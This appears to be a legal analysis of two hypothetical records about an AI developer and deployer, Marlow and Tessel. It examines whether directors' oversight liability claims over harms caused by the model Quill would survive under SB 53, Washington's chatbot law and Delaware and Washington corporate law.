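| Record, company and harm | Who owed a duty | Kind of risk | Reporting system | Red flag | Response | Would a claim survive dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Marlow, hospital attack | Directors and safety chief | Legal | Yes | No, a yellow flag | Safeguards, new test, limits on use | No |
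| A: Marlow, self-harm | Directors and safety chief | Mostly business | Yes | No, a yellow flag | Helped Tessel fix the model | No |
| A: Tessel, hospital attack | Directors, probably officers | Business | Yes | No, a yellow flag | Accepted the limits on use | No |
| A: Tessel, self-harm | Directors, probably officers | Legal | Yes | Probably | Fix, new test, weekly counts, stricter filter | No |
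| B: Marlow, hospital attack | Directors and safety chief | Legal | No | Yes, but only one director knew | None | Probably |
| B: Marlow, self-harm | Directors and safety chief | Mostly business | No | No | None | Probably not |
| B: Tessel, hospital attack | Directors, probably officers | Business | No | No | None | No |
| B: Tessel, self-harm | Directors, probably officers | Legal | No | Yes, but no director knew | None | Probably not, but close |

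Each company's main legal risk is also a business risk for the other. SB 53 binds Marlow because it trained the model, but it does not bind a company that only sells a model. Washington's chatbot law binds Tessel because it offers the assistant. If a joint board sent its only report to Marlow's directors, Tessel's directors would not be told about their own company's main legal risk.

Marlow's public benefit status changes none of the answers. It would have helped the directors defend a longer delay, but in record B they made no decision about Quill.

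### Close calls in record A

The result on day 5 is alarming, but for Marlow's directors it is probably only a yellow flag, like OpenAI's test results for Astra. They would have faced a red flag if they had learned that Quill was about to reach customers without the second test.

The result on day 12 is closer to a red flag for Tessel, because releasing Quill with a protocol that Tessel knew did not work would probably have broken Washington's law. The second test still found one harmful reply, and Tessel received complaints after the release. But the law requires reasonable measures, and Tessel's directors responded each time. Their position would be much worse if they had read about the five complaints on 30 April and left the filter unchanged.

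Tessel's directors also relied partly on Marlow's engineers, who ran the cyberattack tests. Washington law makes this easier than Delaware law does. Under *Wash. Rev. Code § 23B.08.300*, directors can rely on anyone whose expertise they reasonably believe covers the matter, and the statute does not require the company to have selected that person with care. Directors lose the protection if they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted.

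Good records protect the directors more than they protect Tessel. The nine injured users can sue Tessel under Washington's Consumer Protection Act for their losses and legal fees, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains. A court could also triple their damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Those suits would depend on whether Tessel's measures were reasonable, regardless of what its directors knew.

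### Close calls in record B

#### Marlow and the hospital attack

Marlow broke SB 53 by releasing Quill without the second test or the written approval that its framework required. A claim that the directors ignored a red flag would still fail, because stockholders need at least half the board to face a substantial likelihood of liability, and only one of the eight directors knew about the result on day 5.

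Their better argument is the one Blue Bell's directors faced, that the board never tried to set up a reporting system. It would apply to all eight directors. Marlow's directors could answer that they had a colleague on the joint board and trusted her to speak up. That is reasonable for a first release, but much weaker if the minutes of every board meeting show that nobody asked her anything.

The stockholders could also point out that the directors had never received SB 53's quarterly report on employees' safety concerns. The directors might reply that no employee had raised a concern, but a board that had asked would have a record of the answer.

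The safety chief is in the worst position, because he knew what the framework required and waived it over the phone. He could say he thought a small trial in New Zealand was not a release. But SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), treats a model as deployed once its developer makes it available to a third party for use, except for access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The definition does not exempt small launches or launches abroad. If he honestly misread the statute, he was careless, but the mistake would not explain why he also allowed the full release on day 30 without a second test. As in the McDonald's case, stockholders could probably pursue him only if their claim against the directors survived.

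The early launch in New Zealand also violated SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, by the time it deploys a new model. Marlow had not published one for Tessel. Neither harm began in New Zealand, so the early launch is more useful as evidence of how Marlow treated its rules than as a basis for damages. Marlow's report to California was a week past the 15-day limit, which could lead to a penalty but could not have caused injuries that had already happened.

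Marlow's stockholders might also sue Tessel for helping the safety chief breach his duty. Tessel asked for the exemption and acted on it, so it did more than keep quiet. The stockholders would still have to prove that Tessel knew the safety chief was acting in bad faith. Tessel's head of product could say that he took the approval of Marlow's most senior safety officer at face value.

#### Tessel and the users who harmed themselves

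Under Delaware law, the claim against Tessel's directors would probably survive for the same reason as the claim against Marlow's. The outcome under Washington law is less certain. Fenwick's *Debunking the Myth That Washington Follows Delaware on Issues of Corporate Law* notes that Washington courts have expressly rejected Delaware's rules on some issues. Díaz (2025), writing for the Washington Court of Appeals in *Joe W. Trimm Et Ano, V. Starbucks Corporation*, declined to decide whether Washington should recognise Caremark claims. Since federal judges have used the Caremark standard, the outcome could depend partly on which court hears the case.

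Díaz used Delaware's test for demand futility but applied Washington's statute on charters, which lets a charter excuse directors from liability unless, among other exceptions, they engaged in intentional misconduct or knowingly violated the law. Stockholders must therefore give specific facts showing that a majority of the directors did one of these things. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other judges, but Tingstad's *Showing “Substantial Likelihood of Liability” in Washington Derivative Claims* already recommends it to Washington lawyers as a guide.

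Unlike a Delaware charter, a Washington one might therefore excuse directors who never set up a reporting system, unless they knew what the law required and deliberately did nothing. Tessel's directors never heard about the day 12 result, so the claim would probably fail. It would have a better chance if Tessel's lawyers had sent every director a memo in January 2027 about the new chatbot law and the minutes showed that nobody had asked whether the protocol worked.

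#### Marlow and the same users

Washington's law applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state or controls access to it. Marlow supplies the model but Tessel runs the assistant, so Marlow is probably not an operator. The injuries are therefore mostly a business risk for Marlow.

But if Marlow can make Tessel switch Quill off, the users could argue that Marlow controls access to the chatbot. A court would probably distinguish withdrawing a model from controlling an assistant that could run on another model. The risk is still worth checking when the companies draft the joint board's charter, because they might otherwise give Marlow duties it never planned for.

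#### The missing dissent

Two members objected on day 30, and the minutes do not mention their objections. This barely affects the claim against Marlow's directors, which depends on their failure to arrange reports. The omission matters more if the case survives a motion to dismiss, because the engineer and the user-safety specialist could then testify that they had asked for the tests to be repeated. The officers who voted for release would have no document showing that they had considered the request.

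### Changing one fact at a time

#### No statute applies

Suppose Marlow's revenue was $400 million, below the $500 million threshold at which SB 53 would require it to follow its framework. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Congress could also remove these duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the Trump administration's push for a single federal approach, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Washington's law would not cover Tessel if its assistant only answered customer-service questions and did not build relationships with users.

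The outcomes in record A don't change, since every claim there already failed. In record B, both companies' legal risks become business risks. The claim against Marlow's directors over the hospital attack would then probably be dismissed, and the claim against Tessel's directors over self-harm would no longer be a close case.

The one argument left to Marlow's stockholders would be that the board's failure to arrange any reports on the company's most dangerous product was the extreme case of bad faith that Glasscock left open in the SolarWinds decision.

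#### The joint board votes to stop, and the company releases anyway

Suppose in record A the joint board votes four to two on day 29 to hold Quill because it wants more cyberattack tests. The safety committee of Marlow's directors hears the objections, answers each one in writing and releases the model the next day.

This is the only change that puts Marlow's directors in serious danger in record A. The framework requires the joint board's written approval, so the release breaks SB 53, and the committee's minutes prove that its members knew the approval was missing. If the committee has four members, they make up half the board, and the claim over the hospital attack would probably survive. Marlow could have avoided this by publishing a framework that let the directors' committee override the joint board in writing. The same decision would then have been lawful, and the business judgment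 rule would very probably have protected it.

Tessel's directors would still be safe from a claim over the hospital attack, which remains a business risk for them. The self-harm claim depends on why the joint board voted to stop. If it did so because Tessel's protocol did not work with Quill, and Tessel's directors released the model knowing that, they knowingly broke Washington's law. No Washington charter can excuse that, so the claim would probably survive in Washington too.

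In record B, the chief executives overrule the vote by phone and neither board hears about it. The answers for the directors stay the same even if Marlow's chief executive is also a director, because only two of the eight would then have known about the danger, too few for a red-flag claim. The chief executive would now be, like the safety chief, among the officers with the most to explain.

#### The safety chief is not an officer

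According to Cadwalader's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*, a recent Court of Chancery ruling about the real estate brokerage eXp again treated officers as bound by the duty of oversight. The duty still does not apply to ordinary employees, so if Marlow's bylaws do not make the safety chief an officer, he does not belong in the second column of the table in any of Marlow's four rows.

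The outcomes in record A don't change, because the reports still reached the directors. In record B, the claim against the directors becomes slightly stronger. With an officer responsible for safety, they could have argued that they had left safety to him and reasonably expected him to warn them. Without one, they would have to explain who was supposed to tell them about Quill, most likely the chief executive.
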